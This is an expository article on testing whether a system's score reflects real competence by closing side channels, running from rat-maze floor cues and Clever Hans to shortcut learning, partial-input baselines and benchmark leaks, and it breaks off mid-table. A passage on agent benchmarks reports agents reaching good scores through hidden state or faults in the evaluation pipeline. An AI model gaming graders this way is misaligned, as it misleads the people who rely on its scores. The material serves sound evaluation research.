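# Testing whether a learned competence is real by closing its side channels

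## What the test asks, and its origin in animal experiments

Closing a side channel tests whether a high score on a task reflects the ability the task is meant to measure. A system can often get the right answers from some other source of information, such as the background of a photograph or the wording of a question. The tester removes that source, leaves the rest of the task unchanged, and measures how much the score drops. Researchers now use this method on language models, medical-imaging software, robots and coding agents. Psychologists developed it in animal experiments in the early twentieth century, and most of the difficulties they had still come up.

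### Rats and floors

At the University of Michigan, the psychologist John Shepard built a maze out of identical sections, each with one junction. The rat had to turn left at every junction except one, where only a right turn led to the food. Since the sections were alike, a rat should have been able to find the exception only by kinaesthesis, the sense of its own movement, turning right after a certain number of left turns. The rats learned these mazes easily. Maier (1964) reports in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, the enlarged edition of a 1935 textbook written with Theodore Schneirla, that they learned even a maze with 29 sections.

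That looked too good. Shepard began dropping the rats into the maze at different points, which should have confused any animal that was keeping track of its turns, but they still found the exceptional section. They were recognizing something in the section itself. *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (1936), the doctoral thesis of Shepard's student Quin Curtis, recounts the search for it. Shepard raised the walls to cut off the view of the room, then ran the rats in total darkness; after a few hesitant trials they did as well as before. He straightened the wall panels, bent them the other way, then took the maze down, shuffled the panels and rebuilt it, all without effect. He wiped the alleys with water after each run, and turned the linoleum squares at the junctions around so that any scent trail would lead into the blind alley. The rats still made no errors.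 Then he swapped the piece of floor just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece from the section before it. The rats became confused, and many turned right one section too early.

Shepard believed that the rats were hearing their footsteps resonate differently from place to place on the floor. He inferred this because changes underneath the surface upset them more than changes to the surface itself. After several more years of experiments with floors, Curtis wrote that the new data "do not support or oppose the resonance view".

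In a 1931 master's thesis, Curtis had tried to remove cues from the floor by laying the maze on an inch and a half of sand covered with oilcloth. Maier and Schneirla report that rats that had mastered five sections in an average of 5.3 trials now needed an average of 72.25 trials to learn three, and that two of them still had not learned them after more than a hundred. (They report ten rats, while Curtis's later summary reports six.) When Curtis started the trained rats from new points without the floor cues, they tended to turn right at the third junction from wherever they began, which was the behavior the maze had been built to test.

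In the 1936 experiments, Curtis instead measured how well rats could do from cues in the place itself. The starting point varied from run to run, so the exceptional section lay two, three or four sections ahead and keeping track of turns helped little. Turning at random would give 14.6% errorless runs, and a rat with a fixed habit, such as always turning right at the third junction, could get about 33%. Any higher rate had to come from some difference between the sections.

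| Floor | Errorless runs | Rats in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth concrete | 87.3% | 7 of 8 |
| Sand, 1½ inches, under rubber sheeting | 81.9% | 7 |
| Bare sand, 1½ inches | 66.6% | 7 |
| Sand, 3½ inches | 65.2% | 9 of 11 |
| Sand, 9 inches | 53.4% | 8 |
| Suspended wire mesh | 46.3% | 11 |

Some of these averages leave out rats that failed. Including the missing rat would lower the concrete figure to about 80%, and the mesh figure already includes every animal, so the gap between the last two floors probably means little. The overall trend is still clear enough, and another test links it directly to the floor. On the rubber-covered sand, Curtis took the maze down, slid the sheeting one section towards the start and rebuilt the walls where they had been. Before the move, the seven rats had turned right in the correct section about 34 times out of 42. Afterwards they turned right there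 6 times, and 33 times in the section that now had the correct section's old piece of rubber under it.

Curtis never managed to eliminate the floor completely as a source of cues. Seven of the eleven rats on the wire mesh still beat the 33% ceiling. On bare sand, stirring the surface disrupted the rats' performance the first time but then stopped having any effect, perhaps because they had switched to deeper layers or to some other cue.

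### Feynman's "Mr Young"

Most people who have heard of this work know it from the physicist Richard Feynman's Caltech commencement address, *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974). Feynman described how a Mr Young tried in 1937 to train rats to go to the third door along a corridor from wherever he let them in. The rats instead went to the door where the food had been the time before. Young painted the doors to match, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and covered the corridor to hide the lights and the room, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they recognised it by the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand, which forced them to learn to go to the third door. If he relaxed any of these conditions, the rats could again tell which door had held the food. Feynman thought this a first-rate experiment and complained that later researchers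 running rat experiments had ignored it.

For decades nobody could identify Mr Young. The online essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* concludes that he was probably Curtis. The obvious candidate, the animal psychologist Paul Thomas Young, had held a doctorate for nearly twenty years by 1937 and seems to have published nothing about sand. Curtis's work matches Feynman's story in its use of sand, its rule of going to the third choice from any starting point, and, within a year, its date. Feynman could have heard of the work at Cornell, where Curtis had done postdoctoral research and Feynman later taught, or at Michigan, where Feynman lectured in the late 1940s. This evidence is circumstantial, since no document connects the two men, and the wrong name remains unexplained.

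If the identification is right, Feynman's version is simpler than the original. In the speech, sand solves the problem, whereas in the thesis, rats on nine inches of sand were still picking up cues from an unidentified source. The charge that other psychologists neglected the work also needs qualifying, because Shepard gave them little to read. He published a one-page notice in 1929 and then almost nothing. When he submitted a full account in 1959, the editor rejected it on the grounds that floor cues had been known about for a long time.

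### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* recounts that a commission of thirteen under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. The commission was right, and von Osten was sincere, but Hans could not add.

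In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes two tests that kept the questioner from giving the horse the answer. In the first, the experimenters held up number cards without looking at them, so nobody present knew the number. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it. In the second, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear without hearing the other's, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right. When they repeated the problems knowing the sums, he got 29 out of 31 right. The answers evidently came from the questioner.

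The second closure was meant to find out which sense Hans used to pick up the cues. Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 right when he could. In 11 more tests, nobody could be sure whether he saw the questioner. Hans wore the blinkers in both conditions, so their discomfort cannot explain the failures.

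An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how easily this could have gone wrong. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether he had managed to. He was right in 24% of the 25 tests where he clearly saw nothing, and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as tests without sight. Combining the two groups gives a score of about 53%, which makes it look as though Hans had little need of his eyes. Newspapers reported that he could answer in blinkers.

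Von Osten also ran a closure test. He thought that Hans heard the questions, even unspoken ones, and tried to prove it by blocking the sound, with ear-muffs for instance. In 20 tests with hearing supposedly blocked, 95% of the answers were wrong; in 28 with it supposedly open, every answer was right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with hearing blocked. He attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. In his view, von Osten expected the horse to fail when its hearing was blocked, and so gave it different signals with his body, a channel the test had left open.

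The signal was a tiny movement of the head. After putting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up a little, involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Reading such small movements took considerable skill, but it was not arithmetic. Pfungst then used the signal deliberately. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps; he asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. This step is worth copying because closing a channel shows only that performance depends on it, while producing any answer at will through the channel shows what the animal was responding to.

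### The terms

A *competence* here is the ability that people take a score to show, stated together with the information the system is supposed to use. For Hans, it was working out a sum from the given numbers. For medical software, it might be recognising pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs, which is a stronger claim than doing well on a particular set of X-rays. The *intended route* is the path from input to answer that the task was designed to test. In a program that labels photographs, this route goes from the shape of the animal to the word "cow".

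A *side channel* is any source of information, other than the intended one, that can lead to the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray had come from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well this way, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. A *shortcut* is a learned strategy that uses a side channel instead of the intended source. For example, a network trained on images of cows in pastures may identify them by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach.

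*Ablation* means removing or disabling an input, or an internal part of the system, to measure the effect. *Closing a channel* means making a source of information unavailable or uninformative while leaving the rest of the task as it was. Ablation can leave a channel open, as happened with Curtis's rats when he stirred the top of the sand. It also happened with a hiring tool Amazon developed, which preferred men. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names from the résumés did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

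In a toy experiment in the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues closed a side channel properly. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. On pictures where position no longer predicted category but the shapes were just as clear, it did no better than random guessing.

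### Why training produces shortcuts

That network's training had worked normally. Training adjusts a network to give more right answers on its examples, and on those examples a rule based on position worked as well as the one the designers intended, based on shape. So did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule a network learns therefore depends on which is easiest for it to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues trace that to several sources. One is the architecture: a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have used the position rule. Another is the standard measure of error in classification, which does little to drive further learning once the network has found one simple predictor that works. The usual optimisation methods also tend to produce simple functions. More data rarely helps by itself, because a bigger collection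 of cow photographs still mostly shows cows on grass. The usual check, a test set drawn at random from the same collection, misses the problem because its cows are mostly on grass too.

Curtis's rats fit the same description well. On ordinary floors, they relied on cues from the floor. On sand under oilcloth, which made those cues hard to detect, they kept track of their turns instead. When Curtis made the turns unreliable, they went back to using floor cues, with or without the sand.

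## Stating the claim and choosing which channels to close

A test plan starts with a claim of the form "system S does task T using information X". For the horse Clever Hans, the claim was "Hans answers arithmetic problems using the numbers in them". Hans usually gave the right answers, and the argument was about where he got them.

The choice of X also determines what counts as a side channel. For example, an AI agent might answer obscure factual questions by searching the web. Answering from memory is the intended route if the claim is that the agent has learned many facts, but it is a side channel if the claim is that the agent can find scattered evidence. To test the second claim, the tester needs questions whose answers the agent has not already learned.

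### Drawing the routes

The next step is to draw every path from the available information to the right answer, including unintended ones. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for web-search questions. These questions give several clues that together fit only one answer, and designers often try to make them harder by adding more clues to the chain. But any subset of the clues that fits only one candidate is enough to identify the answer. A solver with no relevant memories therefore needs only as many searches as the subset that takes the fewest, even if the designer overlooked that subset. If one search is enough for some subset, the question requires only one search, however long the intended chain.

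The amount of work an agent does is a poor guide to how it reached its answer. On OpenSeeker, an existing question set, Deng and colleagues' test agent made about 50 search calls per solved question. But the right answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds, and in 20% of solved questions the agent named it before any search result showed it.

A diagram of the possible side channels has to include those between the answer and the score, as well as those leading to the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent: the agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and it scores well if and only if it succeeds. Side channels can violate either condition. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found shortcuts to a good score in 24 tasks of the AutoLab benchmark,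 and traced 19 of them to hidden state that agents could access or to the evaluation pipeline.

For the search agent, the drawing might look like this. The shortcuts through clues and memory follow Deng and colleagues.

| Route | Way to close it |
|---|---|
| Clues → several linked searches → answer | Leave open (the intended route) |
| One unusual clue → answer | Use clues that each fit many candidates |
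| One web page covering several clues → answer | Take the clues from different sources |
| Name or exact number in the question → search that skips steps → answer | Withhold names and give ranges for numbers |
| Memory from training → answer | Ask about obscure subjects |
| Answer key, or files from an earlier run → answer | Isolate the grader's files and start each run afresh |
| Fault in the grader → good mark without the answer | Give the grader wrong answers and check that it fails them |

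A first diagram of the channels will probably miss some. Shepard had dealt with the view, the walls and the scent before he considered the floor. Deng and colleagues looked for channels they had missed by running a strong search agent on each draft question and rewriting the questions it solved too easily.

### Three questions that sound alike

Testers often want to know whether anything can pass the test without X, whether this system can, or whether this system uses X when everything is available, and each question needs its own design.

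Whether anything can pass without X is a property of the test. To check it, the tester withholds X and tries the strongest solvers available, preferably including some trained on what is left. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions about images without the images, and at least one model answered correctly on 2,190 of them. Some of that is luck, since five models guessing independently on a four-option question would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. Including the images raised accuracy by about 1 point on one set of medical questions but by 77 points on questions about documents. Failure by every solver is weaker evidence than a success, because a better solver might still pass without X.

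To learn whether a system can pass without X, the tester runs that system with X withheld and everything else unchanged. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports such a run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks. Without the media, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. One task asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat. The model was mostly guessing between the two options, and it correctly answered "behind" the first time but changed its answer on the next two attempts.

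Neither design shows what a system does when it has all its inputs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference, where a model labels one sentence, the hypothesis, as true, false or undetermined given another, the premise. On a standard dataset, a model trained on the hypotheses alone got 70% right, because the people who wrote them had left patterns that hinted at the right label. A model trained on both sentences got 91%, but one could reasonably suspect that it too was mostly ignoring the premise.

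Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false if the premise has her walking the ox in a green field, but true if the premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times. The model trained on both premise and hypothesis got about 73% of 300 such edited examples right, so it was using the premise. It scored only 42% when the edit changed the hypothesis from undetermined to true. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the work to more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on patterns in only part of the input.

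The same distinction applies to agents. In AutoLab, several agents wrote genuine solutions to tasks that had an open shortcut. Their scores on those tasks were earned, but the benchmark still needed repair because another agent might take the shortcut.

### Closing channels singly and jointly

Suppose a system scores 90% on a four-option reading test where the right option tends to be the longest and the file names follow a pattern that gives away the answer. The tester closes each of these leaks alone, then both together.

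| | File names open | File names closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Option length open** | 90% | 88% |
| **Option length closed** | 88% | 25% |

Closing either leak alone lowers the score by 2 points. A tester who stopped there would conclude that neither leak explains the score and that the system can read. Closing both lowers the score to the chance rate, so the system shows no sign of reading. The leaks are redundant channels, so leaving either one open hides the effect of closing the other.

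If one channel in the table were the intended one, a score of 88% with the side channel closed would show that the system can do the task using that intended channel. It would not show which channel the system uses when both are open.

Gardiner, Atema and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration and Behavioral Plasticity in Sharks from Different Ecological Niches*, found that some sharks can substitute one sense for another when hunting. They blocked smell by plugging the sharks' nostrils with cotton soaked in petroleum jelly, and sight by covering their eyes with black plastic. Blacktip sharks and bonnetheads normally detected prey first by smell. With smell blocked, they still found prey by sight and caught it, but with both senses blocked they did not detect it. Blocking smell alone stopped nurse sharks from feeding. Whether one sense could replace another also depended on the stage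 of the hunt. Blinded bonnetheads could detect prey by smell and track it, but they never managed to strike.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) gives a simple model of how redundancy hides shortcuts in a trained network. Each cue adds its weight to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The network is right when the total is above zero. If the intended cue has weight 1 and two shortcuts have weight 0.8 each, the total is 2.6 when all three point to the right answer. Reversing one shortcut lowers the total to 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the network is still right, but reversing both lowers it to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the network is wrong.

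Alavi also trained image classifiers on pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Randomizing one shortcut at a time rarely changed an answer, and a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. A test that measured the shift in the network's preference for its answer found all eight. In the worked example, this preference, or margin, falls from 2.6 to 1 while the answer stays the same. Margins are worth recording whenever the system provides them.

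The work of testing every combination grows quickly. With *k* channels there are 2^*k* combinations of open and closed, which makes 16 for four channels and 16,384 for fourteen. Biologists face the same problem when they delete genes to learn what those genes do. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) used a computer model of yeast metabolism and found that deleting genes one at a time missed at least a third of those that contribute to growth. The missed genes mattered little for growth overall, since the genes that yeast cannot live without accounted for about 95% of the total contribution. For narrower tasks, such as making one particular amino acid, single deletions were much less informative.

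Sampling is one way to reduce the number of combinations to test. Because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disabled parts of a small game-playing network together. They used 1,000 random orderings to choose the combinations and averaged the difference each part made. In the reading example, this averaging would credit each leak with 32.5 points, half of the 65-point drop.

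Closing all the suspected side channels at once takes fewer tests. If the score doesn't fall, the system can reach it without any of them, and the tester doesn't need to test combinations. If the score falls, the tester can reopen the channels one at a time to see which restore it. In the reading example, reopening either leak brings the score back to 88%. Reopening channels one at a time can miss those that help only in combination, such as two channels that each carry half of a code.

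### A fault detector with fourteen sensors

Picking the channel that looks most informative can also mislead. In *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators*, Cencillo, Concepción and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict faults in a particle accelerator's power supplies. Fourteen sensors record each pulse of current. They first checked how well each sensor's average reading separated normal pulses from those just before a fault. Output voltage was the most broadly informative, differing clearly for every type of fault.

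They then blanked one sensor at a time in the trained networks and measured the drop in a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. Blanking the output voltage lowered the score by 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the network's design, and blanking C-Flux, one of the magnetic-flux sensors, lowered it by 0.22 to 0.28. C-Flux mattered more than output voltage in all four designs, and more than any other sensor in three of them.

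The first measurement shows what a sensor reveals on its own, and the second shows what the network cannot recover from the other sensors. Output voltage and C-Flux are strongly correlated, so the networks may get some of the voltage information from C-Flux. Another sensor records how fast the output voltage is changing, and blanking it lowered performance by only 0.03 to 0.06. This small drop does not show that the networks ignored the sensor, because they could probably work out much of the same information from the voltage itself.

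Closing a single channel can also exaggerate its importance. In the standard design, blanking C-Flux alone reduced performance by 0.275, and blanking either of the other two flux sensors alone reduced it by about 0.06. Yet blanking all three together reduced it by only 0.273. One plausible explanation is that a flat reading beside two live ones never occurred in training, and that the unfamiliar combination itself causes some of the drop.

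### Controls

A *negative control* checks for that kind of damage. The tester removes or alters something irrelevant in the same way, and the score should barely change. Pfungst controlled for this by keeping the blinkers on Hans in both conditions.

The standard of comparison can change a test's result. Alavi tested whether image classifiers relied on features such as the background by comparing the effect of changing the background with the effect of simple pixel edits known to be harmless. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, which only swapped in, for example, another background of the same type, also looked important. These false alarms disappeared when Alavi used placebos as the standard instead.

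A *positive control* is a case known to depend on the channel. Without one, a closure that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the system may not need the channel or the test may fail to detect that it does. *Planting a cue* can create such a case. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) describes two copies of a driving model trained on road images with a small added patch. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering and the road was uninformative. For the other, the patch was uninformative and the copy had to use the road. A method for finding which parts of the image determined the steering identified the patch in the first copy and mostly other parts of the image in the second. A closure test could use the same pair, since covering the patch should ruin the first copy's steering and leave the second's almost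 unchanged.

Positive controls can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports one in which researchers disabled a direction inside a language model that should have mattered for predicting a particular word. Across four combinations of model and layer, their test detected the effect in 7% to 100% of cases. In the combination with the 7% rate, the manipulation usually didn't work as intended. It harmed prediction of the chosen word less than prediction elsewhere 93% of the time, so the low detection rate is weak evidence about the test's sensitivity.

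The last check is that someone with the competence can still do the task. If closing a channel also removes information the intended route needs, even a competent system will fail. Srikanth and Rudinger had a second person label every edited example without seeing the intended answer, and these labels agreed well with the intended answers. Deng and colleagues made the clues in their search questions vaguer. Replacing "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century" closes a shortcut, but too many such changes can leave a question with several valid answers. When their agent could not solve a draft, they checked for this problem and restored or narrowed clues as needed.

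For agents, the grader needs the same scrutiny. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office colleagues, counts a failure against the agent only if the agent could have known what was expected and could have done it in the simulated workplace. While building tasks, its designers often found that they were about to mark an agent down for not knowing something it could not have known.

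## Withholding the question or the image

In a partial-input test, the tester withholds something the task is supposed to require, such as the question or the image, and scores the answers. If the score still beats guessing, some of the right answers must come from the remaining input.

### Running the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. In natural language inference, this usually means deleting the premises and training on the hypotheses alone.

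The result needs a baseline. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the chance rate is enough. If some answers are more common than others, the fair comparison is the *majority baseline*, the score from always giving the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested models without premises on ten datasets. On one dataset, the model got 85.27% right, which was the same as the majority baseline. On SNLI, the dataset Srikanth and Rudinger later used, the same kind of model got 69.00% against a majority baseline of 34.28%. It beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of those six it also beat the best published result from models that had the premises.

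Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the signal in SNLI to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. Workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one true, one false and one undetermined. For false hypotheses they often wrote "nobody" or "sleeping", or mentioned a cat, since many of the photos were of dogs. For undetermined ones they tended to add a purpose or a superlative. True ones often contained "animal" or "outdoors", and the worked example in the workers' instructions had used both ideas. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis got 67% right.

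### Prompting a model or training one

With large language models, a quicker version is to leave the image or the question out of an existing model's prompt. This measures what the model can already do without the missing input, while training a new model on the partial input measures what can be learned from patterns in the test. The two methods can give very different results.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, compared a text-only model's scores on benchmarks of visual understanding before and after training it on test questions and answers. They split each test set into five parts, trained the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gave to the right option. For numerical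 questions, it reflects how close the model's estimate was to the right answer.

| Benchmark | Prompted without images | Trained without images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates, and their answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one. A model cannot predict these patterns in advance, but it learns them quickly from examples.

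MMMU, a set of college-level questions, is the opposite case. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training on the test's own text added little, although it added 5.4 points by a cruder measure, how often the trained model's top choice was right. GPT-4o therefore seems to have relied mostly on knowledge it already had, which changing the answer patterns would not remove.

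Testing a text-only model by prompting alone can also make a weak benchmark look sound. Before training, the model scored near chance on both MMStar (24.2), whose designers had selected questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5). After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

A model may learn to exploit a benchmark's shortcuts without training on the test answers. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could achieve nearly all of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding without the video.

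In prompted tests, the model may also decline to answer. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong, while others give an unusable answer the score expected from a random guess. The choice will matter more as developers train models to refuse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a training method that cut the rate of answers unsupported by the image from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images but also refused some questions about valid ones. The remaining unsupported answers came when the models were given a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. Such a model would do very badly on a blind test, yet it might still answer from the question's wording whenever it is shown a plausible image.

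### Patterns that only the whole input reveals

A dataset can still be flawed even if a model given only part of each input fails on it. Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show this. In the first, they replaced each premise with the name of the correct label and included every hypothesis three times, once with each label. A model that sees only the hypotheses can do no better than guess, because each one appears equally often with every label, but a model that also sees the premises can read the answer from them.

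Testing the premises alone would catch that, so in the second dataset they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | true | undetermined | false |
| **Premise has C** | false | true | undetermined |
| **Premise has E** | undetermined | false | true |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. If the code words were the only cues, both partial-input tests would find no shortcut, even though a model with the full input could get a perfect score without understanding any of it.

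These are artificial cases, so Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in SNLI. Their model got 70.10% right from the hypothesis alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "false". In the training data, children near a camera are usually smiling at it, and hypotheses in which they are crying are false. "Camera" does not contradict "the boy is crying", and a person who saw only those words would not say that it did, even though the association could be called sensible knowledge about photographs.

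A failed test therefore rules out only the patterns that the particular model could find in the particular part it was given.

### Answering from the options alone

A stricter test for multiple-choice questions is to show the model the options but not the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) on three benchmarks, ARC (school science questions), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. Llama 2 had the largest margin on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may have differed in style.

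The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the models had seen the test questions in training and remembered the answers. To check, they gave the models the question with no options, with blank options, or with the right answer repeated for all four letters, A to D. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

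The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. To test this, Balepur and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as true or false, then converted the judgments into a score comparable to the ordinary one. A model got 1/*n* if it called *n* options true and the right one was among them, 0 if it called only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it called none true. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so they were evidently also comparing the options.

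The third explanation was that the models could work out what the question had been. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the options alone, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than an unrelated one. They then read 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original, compared with none among its wrong answers.

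Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve newer models that can write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Longer reasoning added little in the options-only condition, but all the models still scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

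The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they answer without seeing the question. In 180 samples from three models on ARC, some of the strategies were plainly superficial. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In another case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The withheld question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, so the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen appliance that was also correct, Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

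More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, or tried to infer the question. When a model wrote down a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model went on to answer correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

The direction of causation is unclear. A model that infers the question will usually find the answer, but a model that picks the right option for some other reason and then writes a question to fit it will also tend to come close to the original question. The written reasoning may not be a faithful record of how the model chose its answer. It passed some standard checks, such as GPT-5 being able to predict the chosen answer from it more than 90% of the time, but Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

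Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, favour memory, the explanation that the 2024 study had set aside. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, showing them the answer options without the questions. Shuffling the options barely changed accuracy, with the average on ARC going from 38.37% to 38.19%. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions lowered accuracy much more. Qwen2-72B, for example, fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that models memorise particular sets of options along with the answer. To show that this can happen, they trained Llama 2 on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

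The training experiment shows that memory can produce such scores, but not that it produced them in the models people actually use. The replacement test doesn't show this either, because a model needs the original set of options whether it remembers the answer or infers the question. The 2024 memory check doesn't rule memory out, because it took away the set of options and asked for a letter, so it would miss a model that remembers which text goes with which set. Questions written after a model's training ended would distinguish memory from inference better than either test.

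Whether inferring a missing question counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. A model that reconstructs a science question and then answers it has used some science, so its score is reasonable evidence of scientific knowledge but poor evidence that it reads questions carefully. Inference is most clearly a shortcut on reading tests. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) reports that commercial models beat the majority baseline on five reading-comprehension benchmarks with both the passage and the question removed, which they could not have done by comprehending the passage.

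### Answering without the picture

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues applied the test to models that take images. They first wrote 200 questions about pictures that did not exist and sent the questions to the models with no further instructions. On average, the leading models described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate. When asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle.

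Asadi and colleagues then tested four models from 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts were identical in both conditions, so they told the model to use the image even when there was none. For each model and benchmark, the researchers divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

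These percentages look worse than they are because a model can get some answers right by guessing. VQA-RAD consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that gets 75% with the images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. The average also hides differences between models. For three of the benchmarks, the paper gives counts of right answers without images, which readers can use to calculate the ratios.

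| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
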